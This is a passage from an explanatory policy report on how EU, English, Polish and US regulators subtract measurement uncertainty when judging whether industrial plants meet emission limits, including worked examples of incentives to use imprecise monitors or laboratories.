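Countries have chosen their own ceilings for substances that have no EU ceiling. The table in *Requirements for maximum measurement uncertainty in continuous emission measurement (AMS)* (2022), from the Association of German Engineers (VDI), covers eight countries, seven of which have a figure for ammonia. Five use 40%, one uses 30%, and one uses 40% below 20 mg/m3 and 10% above. For mercury, four countries use 40% and one uses 30%. For nitrous oxide and methane, one country uses 20% and another uses 40%. If the ammonia limit is 10 mg/m3,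 a plant with an average of 13.5 mg/m3 passes if it deducts 40% of the limit (leaving 9.5) but fails if it deducts 30% (leaving 10.5).

A ceiling on a monitor's uncertainty does not always entitle the plant to a deduction. In England, when a plant has to calibrate an ammonia monitor but has no ammonia limit, the laboratory uses a notional limit of 10 mg/m3 and an uncertainty of 40%. The Environment Agency says these figures are only for the variability test and plants may not use them to reduce reported results.

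Poland has written the most detailed rule among these examples. The Polish Ministry of Climate and Environment's *Verordnungsentwurf über die Überprüfung der Einhaltung des Emissionsgrenzwerts unter Berücksichtigung der Messunsicherheit* (2023) is the German version of the impact assessment that accompanied the draft rule. It explains that Polish law dealt with uncertainty for combustion plants, incinerators and titanium dioxide works, but not for limits that come from the best available techniques conclusions. The ministry estimated that the rule would affect about 820 installations. It also found that most member states subtract uncertainty in the operator's favor, but some use the standard deviation and others the expanded uncertainty, and the percentage may apply to the reading or to the limit. If the 20% in the sulfur dioxide example applies to the reading of 235 rather than to the limit,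 the operator subtracts 47 instead of 40, and a plant could average 250 and still pass.

Poland's final regulation, *Rozporządzenie Ministra Klimatu i Środowiska z dnia 8 marca 2024 r* (2024), published in the official journal Dziennik Ustaw, lets the operator deduct either the monitor's own expanded uncertainty from QAL2 or a fixed percentage of the measured average, such as 20% for sulfur dioxide, whichever is smaller. An average is valid only if its uncertainty is within the maximum for that substance. A plant with an exemption allowing a higher emission limit may not deduct more than the maximum that would apply under the normal limit.

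Suppose the daily limit is 200 mg/m3, the monitor reads 235 all day and its own uncertainty is 25. The operator deducts 25, because that is less than 20% of the reading (47), and the result of 210 is a breach. Polish authorities calculate the size of the breach from the unreduced average, so it counts as 35, not 10. If the monitor's uncertainty were 36, which is still within the ceiling of 40, the result would be 199 and there would be no breach. An extra 11 mg/m3 of uncertainty would erase an exceedance of 35. The smaller-of-two rule therefore limits the gain from a worse monitor but does not remove it.

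The two Polish amounts also involve a technical dispute. The regulation treats the QAL2 figure as the monitor's actual expanded uncertainty. Speziale and Robinson argue in Envirotech Online that the QAL2 standard deviation is not a sound basis for the overall uncertainty, which also includes the uncertainty of the reference method and the quality checks. The QAL2 figure can be too high because it includes the laboratory's random scatter, which the monitor does not cause, or too low because it omits any bias in the reference method and any change in the monitor after calibration.

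*The European Union's Large Combustion Plant BREF* (Graham, 2021) describes further differences in how authorities in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom combine the directive's monthly limits with the annual and daily levels in the conclusions for power plants. *Article 15a of the IED 2.0* (2024), a European Commission letter to officials and stakeholders, explains that the EU revised the directive in 2024 partly to end such disparities.

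### Why percentage ceilings become hard to meet as limits fall

A ceiling of 20% of the limit is 40 mg/m3 when the limit is 200, 10 when it is 50 and 6 when it is 30. The scatter permitted in the variability test shrinks in proportion, from 19.9 to 5.0 to 3.0. A monitor's actual uncertainty does not fall in proportion, because much of it comes from sources that do not depend on the pollutant's concentration, such as electronic noise, interfering gases and losses in the sampling line. A monitor with an uncertainty of 8 mg/m3 is therefore within the ceiling at a limit of 50 but over it at a limit of 30.

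INERIS, the French national institute for industrial environment and risks, provides evidence on the size of the problem. Its engineers burn gas, oil or biomass in a boiler, add pollutants to the exhaust and send it around a heated loop with 12 sampling ports, where accredited teams measure the same gas side by side. Speziale reports the results at the daily limits for incinerators. The last column gives the lowest limit at which the reference method would meet the uncertainty target in its standard.

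| Pollutant | Daily limit (mg/m3) | Directive's ceiling for the monitor | Target for the reference method | Uncertainty INERIS found for the reference method | Lowest workable limit (mg/m3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 200 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 75 |
| Carbon monoxide | 50 | 10% | 6% | 12% | 120 |
| Total organic carbon | 10 | 30% | 15% | 30% | 50 |
| Dust | 10 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 50 |
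| Hydrogen chloride | 10 | 40% | 30% | 100% | 50 |

Nitrogen oxides are the only pollutants for which the reference method is clearly more precise than the monitor it calibrates. For dust and hydrogen chloride, the reference method is less precise than the directive requires the monitor to be. The relative uncertainty of reference methods rises at lower concentrations. For carbon monoxide, the INERIS comparisons gave an uncertainty of 10% to 22% at 50 mg/m3 and 75% at 10 mg/m3.

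Calibration records from working incinerators show that monitors can be inaccurate when emissions are close to zero. In an annual check of one dust monitor, higher readings tended to go with lower reference results. The monitor still passed the variability test because the differences were tiny compared with the limit. At another plant, a mercury reading of 2.2 micrograms per cubic meter corresponded to reference results of 2 and 3 during calibration, but about 7 in the annual check ten months later. Such errors rarely affect whether a plant is found compliant while the limits are many times higher than the emissions, but they could do so often if the limits are lowered to the levels at which plants operate.

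The waste industry commissioned the INERIS study and had an interest in large uncertainty figures, which support higher limits or bigger deductions. The EU bureau preferred to estimate uncertainty by adding up an instrument's known sources of error. This gives much lower values than comparing results between teams, which includes differences in sampling and in how people work. The comparison better reflects what happens when a plant changes laboratories, but it describes a single laboratory's repeatability less well. The Environment Agency, a regulator, finds the 10% ceiling for carbon monoxide difficult to achieve in practice, and Graham warns that existing reference methods may not meet the uncertainty requirements at the low end of the new ranges for power plants.

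If a monitor's true uncertainty is larger than the ceiling, the ceiling protects the public from an inflated deduction, but compliant plants risk appearing to exceed the limit. Suppose the dust limit is 5 mg/m3, the deduction is 1.5 and the true expanded uncertainty is 4. A plant that really emits 4 has about an 11% chance of appearing to exceed the limit, compared with under 0.1% if its uncertainty were 1.5. A plant that really emits 8 has a 23% chance of appearing to comply. If most of the error comes from calibration, these are the chances that the plant will be misclassified day after day until the next calibration.

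Regulators have responded by relaxing the ceilings at low limits. The Polish regulation fixes the maximum uncertainty at 1.5 mg/m3 for dust limits under 5, at 0.8 for hydrogen chloride and hydrogen fluoride limits under 2, and at 2 for carbon monoxide limits under 20. With a dust limit of 3, the maximum is therefore half the limit. In England, the Environment Agency lets laboratories use 20% instead of 10% in the variability test for carbon monoxide, and 50% instead of 30% for dust when the limit is 5 or less. These changes keep usable monitors in service, but they weaken the restraint on inflating uncertainty wherever the monitor's own uncertainty sets the deduction.

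The Environment Agency has a different solution for dust levels too low for any calibration. The operator may set the monitor to the default conversion factor on its certificate, and the agency accepts the readings for compliance even though it regards them as only indicative. If seven daily averages in a row are above 2.5 mg/m3, the plant needs a full calibration within six months. The agency expects the default setting to generally overstate emissions, so an operator close to the limit has a reason to pay for a proper calibration.

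## The EU's new method: deducting actual uncertainty instead of a fixed allowance

In 2024 the EU set out to replace these national practices with a single method. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024) added Article 15a to the Industrial Emissions Directive. Under the article's first paragraph, the correction that turns measurements into validated averages "shall not exceed the measurement uncertainty of the measuring method". The article also requires the Commission to adopt, by 1 September 2026, a common method for comparing emissions to air and water with permit limits. The method must define validated averages and specify how to account for measurement uncertainty and the frequency of exceedances. A plant that meets the limits based on the best available techniques conclusions will also count as meeting those in Annexes V and VI, so in normal operation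 the new method will take precedence over the annexes' own rules.

Article 15a caps the deduction but does not set its size, so a country can deduct nothing, or only the standard uncertainty. The phrase "measuring method" is also loose. Speziale and Robinson, commenting in Envirotech Online on the Commission's 2022 proposal, which used the same phrase, noted that the wording should strictly refer to the uncertainty of the measured results. A method's uncertainty can be a general figure for a type of instrument, while a result's uncertainty depends on the particular monitor and how well its operator maintains it. If the general figure is 20% of the limit and a plant's own monitor achieves 8%, the loose wording could let the plant deduct 20%, which would in effect restore the fixed allowance.

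### What the Commission proposed in 2024

In its November 2024 letter, the European Commission explained how it wanted to fill these gaps. The letter opened a consultation on what the method should cover, so it is a plan, not a draft law. The Commission had hired a consultancy, Logika Group, to help develop the method, and promised to consult again on a first draft in the second quarter of 2025.

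The main proposal was for plants to subtract the expanded uncertainty of the measured value, at 95% confidence, instead of the maximum permissible uncertainty. The maximum would serve only to check whether a measurement is good enough to use. If a plant has a sulfur dioxide limit of 200 mg/m3 and an uncertainty of 10 mg/m3, and its authority currently lets it deduct the full 20%, the highest monthly average that passes would drop from 240 to 210 mg/m3.

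The Commission also wanted the method to state the verdict in four situations. The letter lists the situations without giving the verdicts, but three of the verdicts follow from the subtraction rule. The table illustrates the situations with a daily limit of 50 mg/m3 and a maximum permissible uncertainty of 10 mg/m3.

| Situation | Reading | Actual uncertainty | After deduction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
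| Below the limit with or without the deduction | 46 | 5 | 41 | Complies |
| Above the limit, but below it after the deduction | 54 | 5 | 49 | Complies |
| Above the limit even after the deduction | 58 | 5 | 53 | Breach |
| Uncertainty above the maximum | 61 | 12 | 49 | Not settled |

When the uncertainty is above the maximum, the authority could declare the measurement invalid and reach no verdict until the plant produces a better measurement. It could deduct only the maximum of 10, which leaves 51 and makes the reading a breach. Or it could deduct the full 12, which leaves 49, and the plant would pass because its measurement was too imprecise to meet the standard. Declaring the measurement invalid still rewards imprecision unless the plant faces a consequence, such as a compulsory retest at its own expense. Without one, a plant could avoid being found in breach by never producing a valid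 measurement.

The Commission proposed a weaker rule for low concentrations, where uncertainty is most likely to exceed the maximum. The compliance report would state that the maximum was exceeded, and national authorities could choose whether to take this into account. This is hard to reconcile with using the maximum as a test of validity. The problem will also become more common, because the 2024 directive requires authorities to set the strictest limits that each plant can achieve, and a percentage ceiling on uncertainty is harder to meet at a lower limit.

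Two other parts of the plan affect the size of the deduction. The Commission did not intend to write the maximum values into the method, because European standards might change them. It would refer to existing sources, so differences such as the 30% and 40% ceilings for ammonia could remain. For periodic tests, it proposed to judge the average of the samples after subtracting the uncertainty. If the uncertainty is subtracted from each sample, a plant with three samples that each have an uncertainty of 15 and independent errors would deduct 15, although the uncertainty of their average is only 8.7.

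### The scatter at calibration as a stand-in

The actual uncertainty must be calculated before it can be deducted, but no European standard contains a complete calculation for continuous monitors. As an interim method, the Commission proposed deriving the uncertainty from s_D, the scatter of the differences between monitor and laboratory measurements in the variability test. This gives an expanded uncertainty of 1.96 × s_D. The Commission conceded in a footnote that this is not a true measurement of a monitor's actual uncertainty, and called it the "most pragmatic option" for a consistent approach.

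The same test already decides whether a monitor may stay in service, so any monitor that passes will have a deduction below the maximum, unless the authority has relaxed the test. The fourth row of the table, which is unsettled, would mostly apply to periodic tests.

Below that maximum, however, the operator gains from scatter that has nothing to do with the monitor. If the errors of the monitor and the laboratory are independent, their variances add:

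s_D² = s_monitor² + s_laboratory²

Suppose an incinerator has a daily limit of 50 mg/m3 for sulfur dioxide and a monitor whose own scatter is 2 mg/m3. The next table shows the effect of the operator hiring laboratories of different quality.

| Laboratory's scatter (mg/m3) | s_D | Deduction | Highest daily average that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 54.4 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 57.1 |
| 4.5 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 59.7 |
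| 5 | 5.4 | None: the monitor fails the test | None |

If the incinerator really emits 57 mg/m3 and the calibration line is accurate, it breaches its limit every day when the best laboratory does the calibration and never when the laboratory with a scatter of 4.5 does it, even though the monitor is the same. The calibration is used for three years, so a few days of noisy sampling would set the deduction for about a thousand daily averages.

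The laboratory's noise adds far less uncertainty to those averages than the deduction implies. After calibration, the laboratory affects the readings only through the line it fitted. With 15 pairs and an s_D of 4.9, the standard uncertainty of that line near the middle of the data is 4.9/√15, or about 1.3 mg/m3. The monitor's random error, averaged over 48 half-hours, contributes only 0.3 mg/m3. If there is no bias, the expanded uncertainty of a daily average is then about 2.6 mg/m3, and the plant would deduct nearly four times as much.

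Chance also affects the deduction, even if every laboratory is good, because fifteen pairs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the true scatter of the differences is 3, about 95% of calibrations will produce an s_D between 1.9 and 4.1, and so a deduction between 3.7 and 8.0. Two identical plants could therefore have quite different working limits for three years. The letter has no rule for an operator who gets a small s_D and pays for another calibration in the hope of a larger one, though few would do that unless they were close to the limit.

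One remedy is for the laboratory to take each reference measurement in duplicate. The authority could then use the differences between duplicates to estimate the laboratory's share of the scatter and subtract it. In the example with a laboratory scatter of 4.5, this would reduce the figure from 4.9 to the monitor's own 2. It would make calibration more expensive, and it would fail if both duplicates shared the same error. The Commission's plan does not include this correction.

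### Is a flawed common figure better than none?

Two years before the Commission's letter, Speziale and Robinson had objected that the calibration scatter is not a sound basis for a result's overall uncertainty. Several of the sources of uncertainty they list mostly don't show up during a few days of calibration. The monitor may drift afterward, or the plant may burn something that puts a new interfering gas in the chimney. The two methods may even measure different substances, one hydrogen chloride and the other chlorides.

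The scatter also does not reflect a laboratory's consistent errors. If a laboratory reads 3 mg/m3 too low in all 15 pairs, s_D does not change, so the monitor's readings will be too low while its declared uncertainty stays small.

The Commission and its critics agree that s_D is not the real uncertainty, but they disagree about whether to use it anyway. Its main advantage is that it leaves little room for judgment. An accredited laboratory calculates s_D with a fixed formula, whereas a full uncertainty calculation involves many estimates, and a cautious or obliging analyst can round each one up. A full calculation would be better metrology, but it would also tend to give larger deductions, and inspectors would find padding harder to detect. Using s_D makes it difficult to declare an inflated uncertainty, but an operator can still choose an imprecise laboratory.

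On balance, the Commission's approach is stricter than letting every plant deduct the ceiling. No plant with a passing monitor could deduct more than before, and a plant with a precise monitor would deduct much less. But in countries that use the standard deviation, the Commission's method would roughly double the deduction, according to the Polish Ministry of Climate and Environment. Poland's own rule, which uses the calibration figure up to a fixed percentage, is already close to the Commission's proposal.

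The drawback is that operators again benefit from imprecise measurements, up to the ceiling, whereas the fixed allowance had removed that incentive. This fits poorly with the European Parliament and Council's stated aim of creating a level playing field through common rules. Two competitors with the same permit and the same emissions could get different verdicts because one hired a better laboratory.

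Under other changes in the 2024 directive, member states should set the maximum fine for the most serious infringements at 3% or more of a company's annual turnover in the EU, and people whose health suffers from illegal pollution should be able to claim compensation. An operator just over the limit therefore has more to lose from being found in breach, and more reason to care about the size of the deduction.

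A return to the fixed allowance would not solve this, because under Article 15a a precise plant may not deduct more than its own uncertainty. A lower cap would help. If plants deducted the smaller of their own uncertainty and half the current ceiling, the incinerator above could deduct at most 5 mg/m3, and choosing the noisiest laboratory over the best would gain it 0.6 mg/m3 instead of 5.3. Compliant plants whose monitors cannot achieve that precision would face more false alarms, especially for dust and hydrogen chloride, where even the reference methods are poor.

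### Where the new method stands

The 1 September 2026 deadline has passed, and web and news searches found no draft, committee vote or adopted text for the Article 15a method. Those searches did not cover the Commission's feedback portal or its register of committee documents, so a draft may exist there. It is unknown whether the Commission kept the proposals in its letter, including the calibration stand-in.

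Related rules under the same directive have moved forward. A committee of member states' representatives approved a draft decision on reporting requirements, according to Europalov's *Industriutslippsdirektivet (IED)* (2026), a page on a Norwegian website about EU legislation. The draft appeared in the EU's committee register on 24 June 2026. The Commission also had until 1 September to adopt operating rules for large pig and poultry farms. It adopted them on 8 October, according to The Brussels Times' *EU cracks down on farm emissions, targeting major livestock producers by 2032*. A delay of some weeks would thus not be unusual.

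Member states are late too. They had until 1 July 2026 to write the revised directive into national law, but none had notified the Commission that it had fully done so. Eunews (2026) reported that the Commission opened infringement proceedings against all 27 on 25 September and gave them two months to respond.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the directive again, and the proposal was still not final in early October 2026. According to a document from the Bundestag, the German parliament, the changes mainly concern the systems companies use to manage their environmental performance. A presentation from the Council of the EU gives examples of articles with proposals for further amendments. They include Article 15(3), the rule on setting the strictest achievable limits, but not Article 15a. The simplification therefore probably leaves the deduction alone, though a weaker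 Article 15(3) would leave more plants with emissions well below their limits.

Until the common method is in force, national authorities have only the cap in Article 15a to apply. Each has to decide for itself whether the uncertainty of "the measuring method" means the uncertainty of the specific monitor in the chimney or a general figure for that type of monitor.

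## Periodic stack tests and the choice of test method

Many plants have no permanent monitor for some or all of the pollutants in their permits. Instead, a contractor visits periodically, for example every three months, samples gas from the chimney and reports a result. If emissions are stable, the Environment Agency generally expects at least three consecutive samples of at least 30 minutes each. Four visits a year are too few for random errors to average out much. The outcome for a plant slightly over its limit therefore depends heavily on how much the inspector deducts from each result.

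### The ceilings in England and Wales

Under the Environment Agency's rules in *Monitoring stack emissions*, a periodic test result below the limit needs no calculation. If a result is above the limit, the agency subtracts the expanded uncertainty declared by the operator's own contractor. It is likely to treat the result as a breach if the remainder is still above the limit, and classes it as an approach to the limit if the remainder is below. The agency publishes a maximum uncertainty for each substance. If the contractor declares more, the agency deducts only the maximum and investigates why the figure is so high.

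In the agency's example, a contractor measures 11 mg/m3 of dust against a limit of 10 and declares an uncertainty of 15%. Deducting 15% of the reading, or 1.65, leaves 9.35, so the plant has only approached its limit. A declared uncertainty below 9.1% would make the reading a breach. The maximum uncertainty for dust is 20%, so the contractor can declare anything between 9.1% and 20% without changing the verdict or prompting an investigation.

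Because the deduction is a percentage p of the reading, the highest reading that passes is L/(1 − p), where L is the limit. With the 20% maximum and a limit of 10, the highest passing reading is 12.5. Without a maximum, a reading of 20 could pass if the contractor declared 50%. The next table shows how far above the limit a reading can be for some of the substances on the agency's list.

| Substance | Maximum uncertainty | Where the maximum comes from | Highest reading that passes, as a multiple of the limit |
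|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 6% | European standard | 1.06 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 10% | European standard | 1.11 |
| Total organic compounds | 15% | Half the figure for continuous monitors | 1.18 |
| Sulfur dioxide, instrumental method | 15% | European technical specification | 1.18 |
| Sulfur dioxide, manual method | 20% | European standard | 1.25 |
| Dust | 20% | European standard | 1.25 |
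| Mercury | 30% | Figures that contractors applied | 1.43 |
| Formaldehyde | 40% | European technical specification | 1.67 |

The agency replaces some of the percentages with fixed amounts when the limit is low. For dust limits below 5 mg/m3, the maximum allowance for uncertainty is 1 mg/m3, so a plant with a limit of 2 mg/m3 can pass with a reading of 3 mg/m3, 50% over the limit.

The ceiling is also higher for combustion plants whose permits require results at a standard oxygen level. For most incinerators that level is 11%, and the contractor multiplies the measured concentration by (21 − 11)/(21 − measured oxygen). The agency allows the uncertainty of the oxygen measurement to count as well, up to 6% of the measured value, so the plant can claim a larger deduction when the chimney gas contains more air. At 11% oxygen, this maximum adds an uncertainty of 6.6%, which raises the total for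 dust from 20% to about 21%. At 15% oxygen, it adds 15%, which brings the total to 25% and raises the highest dust reading that passes from 12.5 to 13.3.

The agency's companion guidance on choosing a monitoring approach, also part of *Monitoring stack emissions*, lets contractors average the results of three consecutive samples and average their uncertainties. The deduction stays the same size even though averaging reduces the random error. If the three results average 11.5 against a limit of 10, and each has an uncertainty of 15%, the adjusted result is 9.8 and the plant passes. If the errors were independent, the average would have a smaller uncertainty and the adjusted result would be 10.5, a breach. If some of the error is common to all three samples, the correct figure is between the two.

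Contractors are not allowed to subtract uncertainty from mass emissions, the total weight of pollutant a plant releases. This addresses Lewandowski and Woodfield's concern by keeping the deduction out of emission inventories.

### What a contractor can declare

Contractors in England and Wales have to follow the international guide to estimating uncertainty, which combines separate sources of error into a total. But if a contractor follows a standard method exactly, the Environment Agency also lets them quote the uncertainties printed in the standard. The standard may give an "internal" figure, for how well one laboratory repeats its own results, and an "external" figure, for how well different laboratories agree, which is normally larger. The agency recommends but does not require an estimate for the specific measurement.

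A good contractor can therefore declare a larger uncertainty than it actually achieves without doing anything improper. Suppose a plant truly emits 11.5 mg/m3 of dust against a limit of 10, and the contractor's real expanded uncertainty is 8%. If it declares 8%, the test finds a breach only when the measured value exceeds 10.9, which has about a 91% chance of happening. If it quotes 20% from a published source, the measured value must exceed 12.5, and the chance falls to about 1.5%. Both declared uncertainties are within the maximum, so neither leads to an investigation.

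The declared uncertainty also leaves out some important errors. Many chimneys have too few access points, or bends that disturb the flow near the sampling point. The agency accepts that nobody can quantify the effect of a poor sampling location, so the contractor adds a remark to the report and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. Sampling speed can also bias the result. The contractor should draw dust into the nozzle at the same speed as the surrounding gas. If the contractor draws it in too fast, the sample contains too many small particles, and the result can be too low. The European dust standard accepts sampling rates from 5% too slow to 15% too fast, so it allows more error in the direction that can make a result too low.

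At least one convention works against the operator. Contractors check for contamination with a field blank, a sample train that they handle as usual but draw no gas through. A blank of up to 10% of the limit is generally acceptable, and under European methods the contractor may not subtract it from the result. If the limit is 10 mg/m3, a reading of 11 mg/m3 could include up to 1 mg/m3 of contamination. Deducting some uncertainty from such a reading is easier to defend than deducting it from one already corrected for the blank.

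### Ceilings taken from the contractors' own figures

For most substances in the agency's table, the maximum uncertainty comes from a European standard. For metals, including mercury, and for the general categories of wet chemistry and analyzer methods, the agency took it from the uncertainties already applied by monitoring organizations, the same firms whose declarations the maximum is supposed to limit.

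A ceiling derived this way catches a contractor who declares much more uncertainty than its competitors, but not an overstatement common to the whole trade. Suppose that contractors can achieve 15% for some pollutant, but cautious analysts usually declare 25%. If the agency adopts 25% as the maximum, the highest reading that passes rises from 1.18 to 1.33 times the limit, and a declaration of 25% looks normal. This can happen without collusion if analysts habitually round doubtful estimates upward.

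But the agency had good reasons to start from current practice. A maximum that nobody could meet would trigger an investigation after almost every test, and for some substances there was no suitable European figure. The maximums for metals, 20% or 30%, also look strict beside Lewandowski and Woodfield's typical figures, which start at 50%. If 50% is closer to the truth, the agency would deduct far less than the real uncertainty, which would put compliant plants at risk of a breach finding. A plant emitting 90% of its limit for a metal with a 20% maximum would have about a 6% chance of a breach finding in each test. A plant at 150% of the limit would still pass about a quarter of the time.

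Comparisons between teams, like the INERIS trials, would give the agency figures that don't depend on what contractors declare. European standards partly serve this purpose, because their drafters prefer to test a method in several laboratories. The agency had revised its table three times by the last update in September 2021, partly to include figures from new standards.

### Choosing between methods

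Prescribing a test method removes some of the operator's influence over uncertainty only if the operator cannot switch to a more convenient method. In the standard reference method for sulfur dioxide, which is manual, the contractor bubbles chimney gas through a solution and analyzes the solution in a laboratory. An alternative uses a portable instrument that gives readings on the spot. The agency's maximum uncertainty is 20% for the manual method and 15% for the instrument.

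If the limit is 200 mg/m3, the highest reading that passes is 250 with the manual method and 235 with the instrument. After the full deduction, a reading of 240 becomes 192 with the manual method, which passes, and 204 with the instrument, which is a breach. A plant that expects readings between 235 and 250 does better with the manual method. Because the official reference method has the larger allowance in this case, requiring everyone to use it would make the limit more lenient.

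The difference is larger for hydrogen chloride. One European method measures all gaseous chlorides, expresses the result as hydrogen chloride and has a maximum uncertainty of 30%. Another measures hydrogen chloride itself and has a maximum of 20%. With a limit of 10, the highest reading that passes is 14.3 with the first method and 12.5 with the second. But the first method may also count other chlorides, which would raise the reading, so it is not clear in advance which method favors the operator.

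These are the largest possible differences, because a contractor that declares 12% gets a 12% deduction by either method. Operators also cannot switch methods freely, because they propose their monitoring when they apply for a permit, and the permit normally specifies the method. An operator would therefore have to plan for the larger allowance before seeing any results, which is much harder than choosing a favorable method after a bad test. Changing laboratories, which Speziale and Robinson warned about, requires no change to the permit.

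### The European test of equivalence

An operator in England or Wales who wants to use a different method from the reference method has to show that the two are equivalent. The procedure is EN 14793, which CEN published in 2017 to replace a technical specification from 2005 and, according to its CEN catalog entry, confirmed after a review that ended in February 2026. It has three steps:

1. The laboratory describes the alternative method and the conditions it is for, including the range of concentrations and the type of gas.
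2. It measures how the method performs, calculates its expanded uncertainty where appropriate, and checks that this is within the maximum for the reference method.
3. It runs both methods side by side, in a real chimney or on a recognized test bench, to check that the alternative gives repeatable results and does not read consistently high or low.

The second step addresses the incentive most directly, because a method cannot qualify if its uncertainty exceeds the reference method's maximum. The third step detects methods that read low, which a limit on uncertainty does not catch. The laboratory fits a straight line through the paired results. If the two methods agree, the line has a slope close to 1 and an intercept close to zero.

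The maximum uncertainty allowed for the reference method may be well above what a skilled team achieves with it. Suppose the maximum is 20%, good teams achieve 10% with the reference method, and an alternative method has an uncertainty of 18%. The alternative meets the uncertainty requirement, and if contractors declare their real uncertainties, a plant that switches to it raises its highest passing reading from 1.11 to 1.22 times the limit. The field comparison may still rule out the alternative if its results are too scattered.

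The procedure also needs a validated reference method, so it cannot be used for a pollutant that has none. CEN regards a multi-laboratory trial as probably the best way to validate a method, but notes that the only other laboratories interested in a specialized method may be competitors. EN 14793 lets one laboratory demonstrate equivalence alone, and the testing body still has to use technical judgment. This is practical but gives an interested party more influence than a joint trial would.

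### Fixed methods in the United States

In the United States, stack tests under the main federal emission standards must use a method from EPA's regulations or an alternative that the agency has approved. EPA's *Clean Air Act National Stack Testing Guidance* (2009) tells state and local agencies to review every failed test and decide whether there was a violation. Its instructions on failed tests include no deduction for uncertainty. Exceeding the limit in a reference method test is one criterion for "high priority" status, which calls for a timely enforcement response.

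This is in effect simple acceptance. Officials reviewing a marginal failure could still consider the method's error, but the plant has no right to a set deduction. A dust reading of 11 against a limit of 10 is a failed test in the US, whereas in England it is an approach to the limit if the contractor declares an uncertainty of 15%. The US plant therefore bears more of the risk of error, and a plant emitting just under its limit has a reason to pay for a better test.

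EPA has made few general statements about uncertainty in compliance decisions. The closest one concerns emission factors, the average emissions per unit of activity that companies and officials use when nobody has tested the plant. When EPA published a draft study of how uncertain these factors are, companies and others asked whether it would change what plants had to do. EPA replied in its *Emissions Factor Uncertainty Assessment* (2007) that it was giving no guidance on using the uncertainty in decisions, that any such use would need a formal rulemaking with public comment, and that it intended no change in practice.

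Under EPA's guidance, a plant also can't avoid a violation by having no valid test. If a plant asks for more time because it knows it would fail, the agency may grant the time through an order, but the plant is still in violation both for missing the test and for exceeding the limit. Testing or monitoring violations that substantially interfere with determining compliance are another criterion for high priority status. EPA wrote the guidance after its inspector general criticized weak oversight of state and local testing programs in 2000 and recommended that it address inconsistent reporting and test procedures that varied despite fixed methods.

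EPA can require a test with less random error instead of deducting the error. According to EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, the agency proposed raising the minimum gas sample in dust tests at power plants from 1 to 4 cubic meters, to bring random error below 15%. Four times as much gas leaves about four times as much dust on the filter, so a fixed weighing error is about a quarter as large relative to the dust, but the operator has to run a longer test. The proposal accompanied a tighter dust limit for coal plants. EPA (2024) adopted that limit, and the agency's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* later repealed it.

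A plant also cannot rely on a favorable reference test to rule out all other evidence. EPA's older regulations contained wording that some people read as making reference tests the only way to establish compliance. EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) removed that wording so that enforcement cases could also use other data. *Test Methods Matter*, a law review article by Ohta, covers the lawsuits that followed, in which industry argued that the change altered emission limits without a proper rulemaking. The argument has some merit. If officials set a limit using results from one method, and another method reads 10% higher, enforcing the limit with the second method makes it stricter.

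### How EPA checks an alternative method

Under the US standards for hazardous air pollutants, an operator has to validate an alternative test method and get written approval before using it. EPA's *Method 301* (2020) sets out the validation procedure. The tester places four sampling probes within a 6-centimeter square in the chimney, so that all four draw nearly the same gas at the same time. To compare a new method with a validated one, the tester uses each on two of the probes and does this at least six times, for at least 24 samples. The tester can also add a known amount of the pollutant, normally equal to the emission limit, and check how much of it the new method detects.

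A method for use at many plants must have a bias of no more than 10%. If the bias is between 10% and 30%, the method can be used only at the plant where the tester validated it, and the operator must correct all later results. EPA rejects any method with a bias above 30%. A method that the tester checks with added pollutant must also have a relative standard deviation of 20% or less, and one that the tester compares with a validated method must be at least as precise as that method.

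In *Revisions to Method 301* (2018), EPA removed its provisions for methods with a relative standard deviation between 20% and 50%, explaining that poor precision makes bias hard to detect. In Method 301's own test with 12 samples, a bias counts as statistically significant only if it is more than 2.2 times the standard deviation divided by √12. If the relative standard deviation is 5%, the test detects a bias above about 3%. At 20%, the bias has to be above about 13%, and at 50%, above about 32%. A very noisy method could therefore have a bias large enough for outright rejection and still pass as unbiased. An operator who wanted a method that read low would find it easier to get one approved if it was also imprecise.

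A less precise method can meet the requirement to be "at least as precise." The tester applies an F test, which rejects the new method only if its measured variance is significantly larger than the old method's. With six pairs of results from each method and 95% confidence, it has to be more than 4.28 times as large. A method whose true standard deviation is twice the old method's passes about 53% of the time. Under EPA's earlier minimum of four sets of four samples, it would have passed about 67% of the time.

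The F test presumes that the two methods are equally precise, so a small study favors the applicant. EPA criticized the traditional toxicity test for waste water for the same fault. EPA could instead require the applicant to prove that the new method's standard deviation is no more than, for example, 1.5 times the old one's, which would give applicants a reason to collect more samples. The weakness matters less in the United States than it would in England, because a US plant gets no deduction that grows with the method's uncertainty.

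### The case for letting operators choose

Prescribed methods can become outdated. A manual method needs a trained team on site and often a wait for laboratory results, while a portable instrument shows the concentration as it changes and may be more precise, as the lower allowance for sulfur dioxide suggests. If regulators accepted only the methods they already knew, there would be little reason to develop better ones. Insisting on the standard method could also produce a worse measurement. The Environment Agency's *Monitoring of stack emissions to air* (2017), a predecessor of the current guidance, warned that a well-validated method can be less suitable than a less rigorously validated one if the well-validated method was developed for a different application.

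Regulators on both sides of the Atlantic accept this argument. EPA noted in *Test Methods and Performance Specifications for Air Emission Sources* (2020) that it regularly adds approved alternatives to its rules. One aim of that round of changes, as proposed, was to give testers more flexibility (EPA, 2019).

Regulators usually allow the choice if the new method is as good as the old one, which EN 14793 and Method 301 are meant to ensure. Operators can still choose a method because it is cheaper or faster, but they should not be able to gain from poor precision. Water laboratories similarly have to meet minimum performance criteria rather than use one compulsory method.

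Equivalence does not solve the sulfur dioxide problem, however, because both methods are acceptable and they still carry different allowances. The simplest remedy would be a single deduction for each pollutant, whatever the method. Suppose the agency deducted 15% from every sulfur dioxide result. For a plant exactly at its limit of 200, whose contractor uses the manual method at a real uncertainty of 18%, the risk of a false finding of a breach would rise from about 0.7% to 2.5% per test. That small increase is worth accepting to remove the advantage of the less precise method, and the plant could avoid it by switching to the instrument. In the EU, Article 15a would rule out a single deduction for plants whose uncertainty is smaller than the deduction, but the article does not bind England and Wales.

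## Minimum performance criteria for water and residue laboratories

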